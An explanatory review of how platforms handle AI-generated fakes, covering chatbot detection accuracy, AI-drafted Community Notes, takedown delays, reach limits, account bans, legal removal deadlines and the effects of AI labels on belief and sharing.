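Contributors often rely on AI tools to show that something is synthetic, and many notes link to an answer from Grok or another chatbot. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six models on 10,866 images from the AI-generated group and an equal number from the miscaptioned group. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised 52% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 21% of the genuine ones. The most accurate model, GPT-5-mini, classified about 70% of the images correctly.

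All six models were worse at recognising newer fakes. A specialised detector called RINE caught 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%, although its scores may be inflated because the same model had helped to classify the images. False alarms stayed roughly constant, so the decline came from missed fakes. Contributors may find it easy to agree about AI-generated videos because many still contain visible flaws or because contributors can cite a detector. If so, notes on AI-generated media will become harder to write and to agree on as generators improve. Notes that rely on independent evidence, such as satellite images of the place a picture claims to show, should be less affected.

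### Notes drafted by AI

An AI system can write a note in seconds, which could remove most of the wait for a first draft. Supernotes, an early method, combines several existing notes on a post into one that more people might accept, so it can't begin until contributors have written some. Wu and colleagues' prototype, CrowdNotes+, can start as soon as a user flags a post. In one mode, a person supplies links, and an AI model picks out the relevant passages and writes the note. In the other, the model also finds and chooses the sources. Further models then check that the evidence is relevant, that the note represents it correctly and that the note would help a reader.

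Wu and colleagues tested 15 AI models, and the larger ones wrote notes that scored higher than those written by contributors. This result is weaker than it appears because raters had already judged half of the contributors' notes unhelpful, and AI models did the scoring. Even so, only 73% of the notes that raters had found helpful passed all three checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake good writing for accuracy. If so, fluent AI drafts could win approval even when they contain errors.

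The prototype's tests measured the quality of the notes, not how much sooner they would appear. As a rough estimate based on delays on health posts, the typical wait would fall from 17.6 hours to 7.2 if a draft were ready as soon as a post appeared and raters took as long as they do now. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, that would move a post from the group in which notes reduced total reposts by 12% to the group in which they reduced them by 25%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because someone or something still has to pick out the post, and contributors can't rate a note until they see it.

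In July 2025, X began a pilot in which outside developers' AI programs write notes. The drafts still appear only if contributors' ratings pass the usual test of agreement, and these same contributors already leave most notes undecided. If AI programs double the number of drafts but the number of ratings stays the same, each draft receives half as many ratings on average, and good notes could take longer to appear. Faster drafting helps most if X also directs raters to the posts that are spreading fastest.

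Reusing notes avoids both delays. X now automatically adds an existing note to other posts that contain the same image or link. This suits synthetic media, since people often repost an identical file under new captions. The first post of a fake still has to go through the whole process, but later copies can carry the note from the start, so it can affect every repost.

In 2025, Meta began testing its own Community Notes in the United States on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's published rating software as a starting point. TikTok began an American pilot called Footnotes the same year, which also requires agreement between users with differing views. Meta introduced notes to replace its American fact-checking partnerships, but contributors on X draw on professional fact-checks. Borenstein and colleagues found links to them in 7% of the English-language notes that raters considered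 helpful and 1% of those they considered unhelpful. The links were especially common in notes about conspiracy theories and other claims that take more research to refute. If fact-checking organisations lose funding and publish less, contributors will have to do more of that research themselves, and the first note on a claim may take longer to write.

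## Takedowns, reach limits and account bans

A platform can delete a post, hide it from most feeds or ban the account behind it. None of these measures depends on persuading users, whereas a Community Note leaves the post up for anyone who still wants to share it. But the platform first has to find the post and decide what to do about it, and most of the audience may have seen it by then.

### Where the time goes in a takedown

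A takedown has four stages. Software or a user flags the post. A reviewer checks it against the platform's rules and sometimes against national law. The platform then deletes it or blocks it in particular countries, and finally looks for copies. The process can stop at any stage. The fake video of Haifa, for example, stalled at review, and Meta reviewed the French coup video and decided to leave it up.

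Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured the delay from publication to removal. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. The researchers used the 2024 records in which five platforms cited illegality as the reason. They excluded X because its records looked suspicious.

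| Platform | Records | Mean delay | Still online after 1 day | Still online after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 85% | 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 97% | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 99% | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | Over 99% | 90% |

The means come from fitting a curve in which a post has the same chance of coming down every day. The share still online after t days is then exp(−t/τ), where τ is the mean delay, and the last two columns follow from that formula. Some posts stayed up far longer than the curve predicts, and the data exclude posts that the platforms never removed, so the true means are probably longer.

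These records concern illegal content, and many AI-generated falsehoods are legal. Copyright violations account for 92% of YouTube's records, so its 286-day delay is weak evidence of how it handles fake news footage. Delays also varied by type of content. YouTube took an average of 12 days to remove hate speech and 36 to remove defamation. TikTok took 5 days for defamation, 6 for intimate images posted without consent and 54 for fraud. Truong and colleagues excluded the more than 99% of decisions in the database that cite the platform's own rules instead of the law. Removals of fake videos as misinformation would normally be among those excluded decisions, where delays could be shorter or longer.

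Most of the delay seems to come before anyone tells the platform about the post. Platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between a notice and a decision for 2024. In their 2022 reports for Germany and Austria, they reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these figures, but if they are roughly right, faster review would shorten a delay of weeks by only hours. The EU database does not record when a platform first learned of a post. Truong and colleagues recommend adding that date so that researchers can measure the delay before and after it separately.

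Copies can stay online long after the original is removed. If ten people upload the same clip separately and each upload takes an average of six days to remove, the last one comes down after about 18 days on average, or 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10). A platform that automatically matches files can delete identical copies together, but cropping the clip or adding a caption may prevent a match.

### How early a removal has to come

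Truong and colleagues then simulated how such delays affect spread. Their simulated platform has 10,006 accounts linked by real Twitter follower connections, each following about 180 others. Users post new messages or reshare ones from their feeds, preferring messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new messages are illegal. The platform removes each of these from every feed after a random delay, whose mean the researchers varied from two hours to 739 days.

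They compared three outcomes with those on a platform that removed nothing. Prevalence is the average share of users' feeds that illegal messages occupy, reach is the number of different users who see any, and impressions are the number of times users see them. With mean delays below nine hours, all three fell by about 95–100%. With a mean delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. The reduction in prevalence shrank more slowly as delays grew, but was negligible once the mean delay passed 46 days. By this measure, the delays on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were too long for removal to have any significant effect.

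The nine-hour result is probably too optimistic for a fast-moving post. The simulation advances in one-day steps, so a post removed after ten minutes counts the same as one removed after ten hours. Each illegal message has one chance of removal per step. With a mean delay of nine hours, 93% of messages are removed at their first chance, compared with 63% when the mean delay is one day. These percentages are close to the simulated reductions, which suggests the results depend mainly on whether a message survives its first day.

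A rough calculation can fill that gap. If a post's views fall off exponentially with half-life h, and removal comes at a random time with mean delay τ, removal prevents a share of the views equal to

1 / (1 + 0.69 τ/h).

The first column of results below uses Pfeffer and colleagues' half-life of 80 minutes for a typical tweet. The second uses a half-life of one day to represent a post that keeps reaching new viewers.

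| Mean delay | Views prevented, half-life 80 minutes | Views prevented, half-life 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66% | 97% |
| 9 hours | 18% | 79% |
| 1 day | 7% | 59% |
| 6 days | 1% | 19% |
| 31 days | Under 1% | 4% |

A platform that removes posts after an average of nine hours could prevent most of the views of a fake that gathers views slowly, but less than a fifth of the views of an ordinary tweet. If it took as long as TikTok does on average to remove illegal content, it would prevent at most a fifth of the views of either.

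The simulation also assumes that illegal messages are no more appealing than legal ones, so it understates the harm caused by delay if fakes are more engaging than other posts. It further assumes that users see only messages from accounts they follow, whereas a recommendation system can show a fake to strangers.

### Limiting reach while someone checks

A platform that isn't sure about a post can show it to fewer people instead of deleting it. If it hides the post from a share d of the people who would otherwise see it, R falls to (1 − d)R. Growth stops when d exceeds 1 − 1/R. The same threshold applies to the share of people following the second-source rule, but the platform can cross it for everybody at once.

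A strong reach limit reduces a post's spread nearly as much as deletion does. Suppose each sharer leads to two more on average (R = 2), and 1,023 people have shared a post, 512 of them in the latest generation. Deleting the post ends the cascade there. Hiding it from three-quarters of its potential audience lowers R to 0.5, and the cascade then adds about 512 more sharers before it dies out. If the platform does nothing, the next generation alone adds 1,024. The platform can lift a reach limit if the post turns out to be true, although people may have lost interest by then.

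Platforms usually limit a post's reach only after someone suspects it. A "circuit breaker" pauses any post that is spreading unusually fast until someone reviews it, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly. This could remove most of the delay before detection because platforms can measure speed automatically. If each generation takes an hour and R is 2, a post passes 1,000 sharers after about nine hours and a million about ten hours later. A breaker set at 1,000 sharers would therefore stop the post at about a thousandth of the million it would otherwise reach, provided it also caught separate uploads.

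A circuit breaker also delays true stories, because they spread fast too. If one in 20 fast-growing posts is false, a breaker that pauses them all holds up 19 true posts for every false one. All of them, including news of real disasters, would have to wait for a reviewer. A platform could exempt established news organisations, but that would put independent witnesses at a disadvantage.

Facebook told reporters in August 2020 that it was piloting a "virality circuit breaker", but gave them no measure of how well it worked. That October, it used a related practice when it limited the reach of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that the company should not have done so and that it no longer reduces posts' reach in the United States while they await fact-checking. The case is weak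 evidence about circuit breakers because Facebook made a decision about one suspect story rather than responding automatically to how fast a post was spreading. It does show how much a pause can hurt a platform's reputation when the story is politically important and the review is slow.

Truong and colleagues recommend something similar to Facebook's old practice. Platforms would immediately delete only obviously illegal content, and make doubtful posts less visible until reviewers have assessed them properly.

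### What other users do after a ban

An account ban stops a user's later falsehoods before they are posted, so they can't spread while awaiting takedown. Researchers usually estimate the benefit by deleting the worst accounts from old data and counting the falsehoods that remain. This assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way without those accounts.

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested that assumption with a simulation calibrated on 819,952 Italian tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines by 74,234 users. They counted a post as low-quality if it linked to a site with a poor NewsGuard rating. They ran the simulation on 30 networks of 50,000 users for 306 days and modelled a ban on five users from day 186 in two ways. In one version, they deleted those users' later posts from a finished run. In the other, they banned the users during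 the run and let everyone else carry on.

| How the researchers chose the five users | Fall in low-quality share, deleted afterwards | Fall in low-quality share, banned live |
|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index, a score for recent influence | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Machine-learning model of user behaviour | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Number of low-quality reposts | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Signs of coordinated resharing | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

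The benefit of live bans was 21% smaller than predicted with the first method and 12% smaller with the second, although the second result is only borderline significant. The other two methods chose users whose removal made little difference either way. Verdolotti and colleagues attribute the loss to the remaining users, who reshared other low-quality sources after the bans. The loss was larger for the links through which low-quality posts passed from user to user. With the TASH-Index, deleting the users afterwards removed 36% of those links, but banning them live removed only 11%.

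Choosing the right accounts to ban mattered far more than other users' reactions. Blocking a quarter of all users, most of them at random, did little to stop the rumour in the 2023 simulation. In the Italian data, the five most influential spreaders accounted for about 65% of low-quality resharing on the day after the reference date and about 40% over 120 days. But banned users in the simulation never open new accounts. If real users do, bans on a live platform lose more than 21% of their predicted benefit. The median time to a post's first reshare is also 4.9 hours in the model, compared with about six minutes in the real data, so the model can't be used to judge how fast a ban slows a particular falsehood.

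Bans and reach limits might also discourage other users from posting falsehoods. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) looked for this effect among American Twitter users who supported any of 81 false claims about cancer between 2011 and 2021. They used software to separate likely bots from likely humans and compared monthly numbers before and after Twitter announced new policies on removal in 2017 and on limiting reach in 2018.

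After the removal policy, the number of bots fell by 84% and the volume of their posts by 98%. After the reach policy, the number of bots fell by 87% and the volume of their posts by 86%. Neither policy significantly changed how many humans posted the claims or how much they posted. This suggests that platforms can get rid of automated accounts without changing what people want to share.

The size of the fall in bots is uncertain. The bot-detection software could not score a third of the accounts, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. If many of those were bots active after 2017, the count of later bots is too low and the fall looks larger than it was. Karami and colleagues also had no comparison group of accounts unaffected by the policies, so other changes at Twitter could explain part of the result.

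Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation is the clearest example of supply falling while demand persists. In *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) tracked about a million posts on 488 public pages and groups from November 2019 to February 2022. They used data from before the removals began in late 2020 to project how many posts would have appeared without them. Anti-vaccine pages had 51% fewer posts than projected, and anti-vaccine groups had 63% fewer.

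Engagement (likes, comments and shares) with anti-vaccine pages averaged 37% below the projection but repeatedly recovered to the expected range, while engagement with anti-vaccine groups averaged 52% above the projection. Page administrators linked to one another's pages, so followers who lost one could find another. The proportion of such links dropped after the removals began but was back to the projected level by June 2021. Posts about alleged severe side effects also made up a much larger share of the remaining content.

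The removals may not have caused all of that engagement. Vaccines became available to the public during the same months, and engagement with pro-vaccine groups also averaged 52% above its projection. Engagement also doesn't measure how many people were reached. Still, halving the number of posts did not halve engagement with them, so a count of deleted posts is a poor measure of how much exposure a platform has prevented.

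### Legal deadlines for removal

Some governments have responded to slow takedowns by setting deadlines. As of late 2026, the American, Indian and European rules differ greatly in what they cover and when the time limit begins.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Synthetic media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Valid request from the person shown or their representative | Realistic intimate images published without consent |
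| India, official orders | 3 hours | Court order or reasoned government notice | Anything unlawful |
| India, urgent complaints | 2 hours | Complaint to the platform | Intimate images, nudity and impersonation |
| EU Digital Services Act | None fixed; platforms must act "expeditiously" | When the platform learns of the content, for example from a notice | Anything illegal under EU or national law |

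The American *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to real intimate images and to "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. A removal request must be written and signed, and must include enough information to find the image, contact details and a statement that the person shown did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the law on 19 May 2026 and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The FTC says it has since sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools generate sexual images from photographs of clothed people.

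The Act does not cover political falsehoods, so it would not have applied to the French coup video. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill to create a system for reporting AI-generated deepfakes for removal. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, a few senators had raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

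India's rules are much broader. In February 2026 the government cut the time for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three. According to the German broadcaster DW, authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. Platforms must also act quickly when they learn of unlawful synthetic content in other ways, such as from their own checks, according to the legal publisher SCC Online (2026), but the three-hour deadline applies only to official orders. Platforms that disobey can lose their legal protection from liability for what users post.

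Europe has moved away from fixed deadlines for takedowns. German and Austrian laws used to give platforms 24 hours to take down obviously illegal posts and a week for less clear cases. France passed a similar law in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck it down. The Digital Services Act replaced the German and Austrian deadlines with a general duty to act promptly.

Even a very short deadline does little about the time a post spends online before the deadline starts to run. If France had had India's three-hour rule, and a court or ministry had ordered the coup video's removal as soon as Macron heard of it, the video would have been online for a little over five days instead of eight. Under the old 36-hour limit, it would have been six and a half. A deadline helps most when someone finds the post early, as victims of fake intimate images sometimes do.

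### The risk of wrongful removal

The main objection to short deadlines is that platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that Indian platforms may rely on automated systems that can't reliably tell a deepfake from parody or political commentary. Even an accurate detector can remove more legitimate posts than fakes, because most posts are legitimate. If 1% of posts are harmful fakes, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everything else, then out of 10,000 posts it would remove 90 fakes and 495 legitimate posts.

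Penalties can also push platforms toward removing posts. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a fine of $53,088 if it ignores a valid removal request, but the law protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. If a platform expects to be fined for every wrongful refusal, refusing a request that it thinks has even a 1% chance of being valid costs it about $531 on average, which is more than most single posts are worth to it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) criticizes the House of Representatives for advancing the bill over objections from civil liberties groups.

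Evidence that deadlines cause wrongful removals is suggestive at best. Truong and colleagues use figures from the Future of Free Speech, a research project that followed comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. The share was highest in Germany on both platforms, which fits the objection because Germany then had a 24-hour rule. But users also delete their own comments, and platforms may remove legal comments that break platform rules. A comparison of three countries can't separate the effect of the German law from these causes.

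Platforms can remove the wrong posts even when no legal deadline applies. After Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation, the number of posts on pro-vaccine pages fell 26% below its projected level. Broniatowski and colleagues interpret this as accidental removal of pro-vaccine content. However, they found no significant change in pro-vaccine groups, and some page administrators may have posted less.

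Indian officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and the half-life figures support that claim. A platform that receives a three-hour order also doesn't have to decide whether the post is unlawful, because a court or the government has already done so. This largely answers the French Constitutional Council's objection that platforms had no time to wait for a judge. But the government can still order the removal of criticism, and the user has little chance to object first. The French objection applies more to the two-hour rule for complaints, because the platform itself has to judge whether, for example, an impersonation is satire.

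Indian users have begun to challenge the system. The comedian Kunal Kamra asked the Bombay High Court to strike down the rules on blocking content and the government's Sahyog portal, and the case was still pending in July 2026, as Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*. The rules did not require anyone to tell users about an order against them, but a High Court held that natural justice requires such notice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In December 2026 the technology ministry advised platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that this advice does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate legal power. Users who receive a notice can contest a wrongful removal without delaying the takedown, but a post restored days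 later will have missed most of its audience.

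## Labels on AI-generated media

Instead of removing a post, a platform can leave it up with an AI label, which is about how someone made the content, or a warning label, which is about whether the claim is true. Many fakes deserve both. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran an experiment that included every combination of real or AI image and true or false claim:

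| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | People tried to save ballots from an arson attack in Vancouver, Washington | Someone has seen a previously unknown species in Chernobyl |
| AI image | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | A mob of migrants stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

A perfect AI labelling system would mark the posts about Lady Gaga and the hospital, but the posts that need a warning are those about Chernobyl and the hospital. AI labels would therefore miss the Chernobyl story, and they may make people doubt the news about Lady Gaga, which is true.

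Platforms have made some warning labels much harder to ignore than others. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* describes how Facebook and Instagram often cover a debunked post with a notice that users must click through. In 2020 Twitter labeled some election posts, blocked likes on them, and required users to add a comment when retweeting them, so any fall in sharing can't be attributed to the labels alone.

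### How a platform knows what to label

The simplest way to label AI-generated media is to ask uploaders to disclose it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube required creators to disclose realistic AI content, although Instagram's rule did not cover still images. X offered a label but did not require anyone to use it. Disclosure depends on honesty, and people who post deliberate fakes have an obvious reason not to label them.

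A file can also carry a record of its origins. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone creates an image, the software attaches data about the tool, the author and later edits, and a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. The same system can help show that footage is authentic. YouTube, for example, displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos that have the required record.

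C2PA stores its record beside the picture in the file, so ordinary copying and conversion can lose it. Platforms contribute to this loss. When Rijsbosch's team downloaded its own test posts, most of the original signals were gone. Anyone who saved one of those files and posted it elsewhere would have given the next platform fewer signals to check. A missing record is also not evidence that a picture is real, since most older photographs never had one.

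Invisible watermarks are patterns that a generator hides in the image or sound itself and that software can detect but people can't. Google's is called SynthID. In the same test, the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read seemed to survive uploading much better than the attached records. However, a watermark identifies only content from developers who use one, the platform needs the matching tool to read it, and enough alteration can damage it.

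If a file has no usable signal, the platform can run a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI. Detectors tend to miss the output of newer generators, as they did with images from X, and they sometimes flag real work. Partly synthetic pictures are especially hard to detect. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered.

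In May 2026, YouTube introduced an internal system for detecting AI-generated media. Creators can remove labels based on this system, but not labels based on a more reliable signal. This protects people whose real footage gets flagged, but someone posting a deliberate fake can presumably remove the label too.

### How much AI content gets labelled

Platforms label much more AI content than they did in 2025, but they still miss a lot of it. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 (about a third) of the 516 AI-generated posts it uploaded. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test in September with 17 files from ten AI tools.

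| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests used different files, so the columns are only roughly comparable. YouTube's September figure is based on eight uploads. Progress has also been uneven. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, but it missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

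Instagram's improvement is less impressive than it looks because users have to open a post's description to see some of the labels. In a larger sample of posts, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube.

Test uploads probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive posts. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files had detectable signals when the researchers uploaded them. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts already in circulation and examined 500 by hand, including 400 that they had found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Those 400 included 43 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic synthetic media that could pass for authentic. Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43, or 33%.

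With so few deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. It may be lower than 33% for the most convincing fakes, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of being synthetic. The median view count, across all deepfakes in the sample that had one, was 160,000.

### What labels do to belief

Most of the older evidence is about warning labels. In *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), the International Panel on the Information Environment pooled 43 mostly American studies of labels and corrections. On average, labels improved people's judgements of misinformation by 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary) and corrections by 0.55.

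The average effect for labels combines very different results, ranging from 0.09 to 2.88 across studies. The effect was 0.35 for political falsehoods and 0.22 for labels that combined text with a warning sign. These smaller figures are probably a better guide to what a platform could expect, because the results behind them varied much less.

AI labels also reduce belief in a post's claim, but the effect depends on the label's wording. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw no label, and others saw one of several labels beneath the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

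In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for a label saying that fact-checkers had found the post false and 0.27 for one saying that the media was manipulated. In the second, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. This was the strongest label in the experiment, but its effect was no larger than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

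People read some labels as accusations, so a platform can't simply choose the strongest word. In an earlier study by Epstein and others, summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants took "AI generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that its creator intended to mislead. Either of those two labels would be unfair to someone who had used AI for a harmless illustration.

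Labels seem to matter less when AI has written an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-generated made no difference, though most participants believed the labels. A likely reason is that an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades by appearing to be evidence that something happened.

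As with photographs, readers have little to judge news headlines by except trust in the source. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop in perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults, but little effect on anything else it measured.

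### What labels do to sharing

The evidence is weaker for sharing, which determines R. Only two of the studies the panel reviewed tested whether labels changed people's plans to share misinformation, and their combined result was not statistically significant.

Wittenberg and colleagues found that the plain "AI-generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the average across all four labels was 0.15, so the three that did not mention AI must have averaged about 0.19. People may still want to share a striking picture they know AI made, perhaps because it is funny or expresses something they agree with.

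Another possible reason is that people don't notice small labels. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they had missed theirs at first, although they were looking at a single post. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, tested several designs on a mock version of Facebook and found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Full-screen labels worked best, but they also interrupt the user, so they are partly a form of friction.

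Labels seem to reduce engagement modestly on real platforms. On TikTok, posts with an AI disclosure received about 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall than comparable posts without one, according to a *Journal of Consumer Research* study summarised in Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* If sharing of a labelled falsehood also fell by 7%, an R of 2 would become 1.86, and the falsehood would reach about 75% of the population instead of 80%. However, the TikTok figures cover AI posts in general, most of which are not meant to deceive anyone.

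In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of a disclosure policy on a large, unnamed video platform. They compared categories in which AI videos were common with categories in which they were rare. Plays and likes of AI videos fell after the policy began, but labelled AI videos received more engagement than unlabelled ones.

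Li's team suggests that disclosure reassures viewers who would otherwise be suspicious. The results are preliminary, and creators who disclose their use of AI may simply make better videos. But if the team's explanation is right, a label could help a synthetic video spread by making its creator look honest.

Little evidence has yet come from China since it made labelling compulsory. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026), registered in January 2026, is a randomised experiment on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It compares four kinds of AI label with a control group, but the registration contains the design and no results.

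### How labels can mislead

People often take an AI label as a judgment of whether the claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts, six for each combination of image (real or AI-generated) and claim (true or false). One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and for the last group the labeling was wrong on a third of the posts.

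Labels reduced belief in the posts they were meant for, false claims with AI images. Participants believed 15.1% of these claims when the image was labelled, compared with 17.9% when it was not, a drop of about a sixth. That is roughly half the effect of the 30% flag in the 2023 simulation.

But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels, on a scale where zero means guessing. The difference was only just statistically significant.

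The overall result depends on the mix of posts, and the experiment used equal numbers of each kind. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. Labels will do more good than they did in the experiment if most realistic AI images in a feed accompany falsehoods, and more harm as people increasingly use AI to illustrate true stories.

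The extra belief in unlabelled falsehoods resembles what Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called the "implied truth effect" in 2020. When a platform puts warnings on some false stories, people may assume that the rest have passed a check. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for a similar effect from AI labels among 877 German Instagram users. Everyone saw 12 posts, six of them with AI images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels, which read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

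The labels lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much credibility, or 0.05. That is a small increase, but it applies to every image the platform fails to label. If a share c of fakes carry labels, the average fall in belief across all fakes is

0.27c − 0.054(1 − c),

which is positive only when c is above one-sixth, or about 17%. At the 33% that Rijsbosch's team found for deepfakes in risky contexts, labels would lower average belief by about 0.05 standard deviations, a fifth of what they would achieve if every fake had one. At the 14% that Instagram managed in March 2026, they would do very slightly more harm than good. This assumes that the gain for unlabelled images stays the same however many labels people see. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test that, because they always labelled half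 of the AI images.

Real images can lose credibility too. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who believed their image was AI-generated, rightly or wrongly, rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower and showed a similar drop in interest in its newsletter. Some may have suspected the image because they already distrusted the outlet. Labelling the AI images did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the pictures came from.

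The Debrief reports that in one experiment, researchers told more than 400 people that AI had produced certain science posts, and this label made false posts more credible and accurate ones less so. In most other experiments, labels reduced belief in falsehoods, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Wrong labels do the most damage to creators of real work. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that the company had falsely flagged their images. Digital artists in China have had their work flagged so often that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it.

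### What the law requires

The European Union's main labelling rules apply to the makers and users of AI tools, not to social media platforms. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Those who use a generator to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

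The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines interpret "deepfake" to include depictions of invented people and events that could plausibly exist, so an invented newsreader announcing an invented coup could qualify. But the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, who may make up a large share of those who post AI content.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public security and other public interests, and Article 35 lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic media as one way to do so. Under EU guidance, platforms are clearly expected to label such media, but the law does not strictly require it, so a platform that fails to label a deepfake has not necessarily broken any rule.

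China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a compulsory technical standard, impose duties on AI tool providers, users and platforms. Providers must put hidden data in everything their tools generate and add a visible label when the content could confuse the public. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check uploads and label them as confirmed AI content if the hidden data is present, as declared if the user has said so, or as suspected if only a detector has found signs of AI.

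In May 2026 the Chinese regulator went further and required uploaders to choose a label before publishing a short video, as Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports. They must choose from six categories, including AI-generated and fictional content. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reports that the rule extends a pilot with 12 companies, including Douyin and Kuaishou, to all platforms.

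Despite these rules, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on two major platforms in June 2026. One official campaign dealt with 960,000 pieces of problematic content of various kinds in two months, while Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day.

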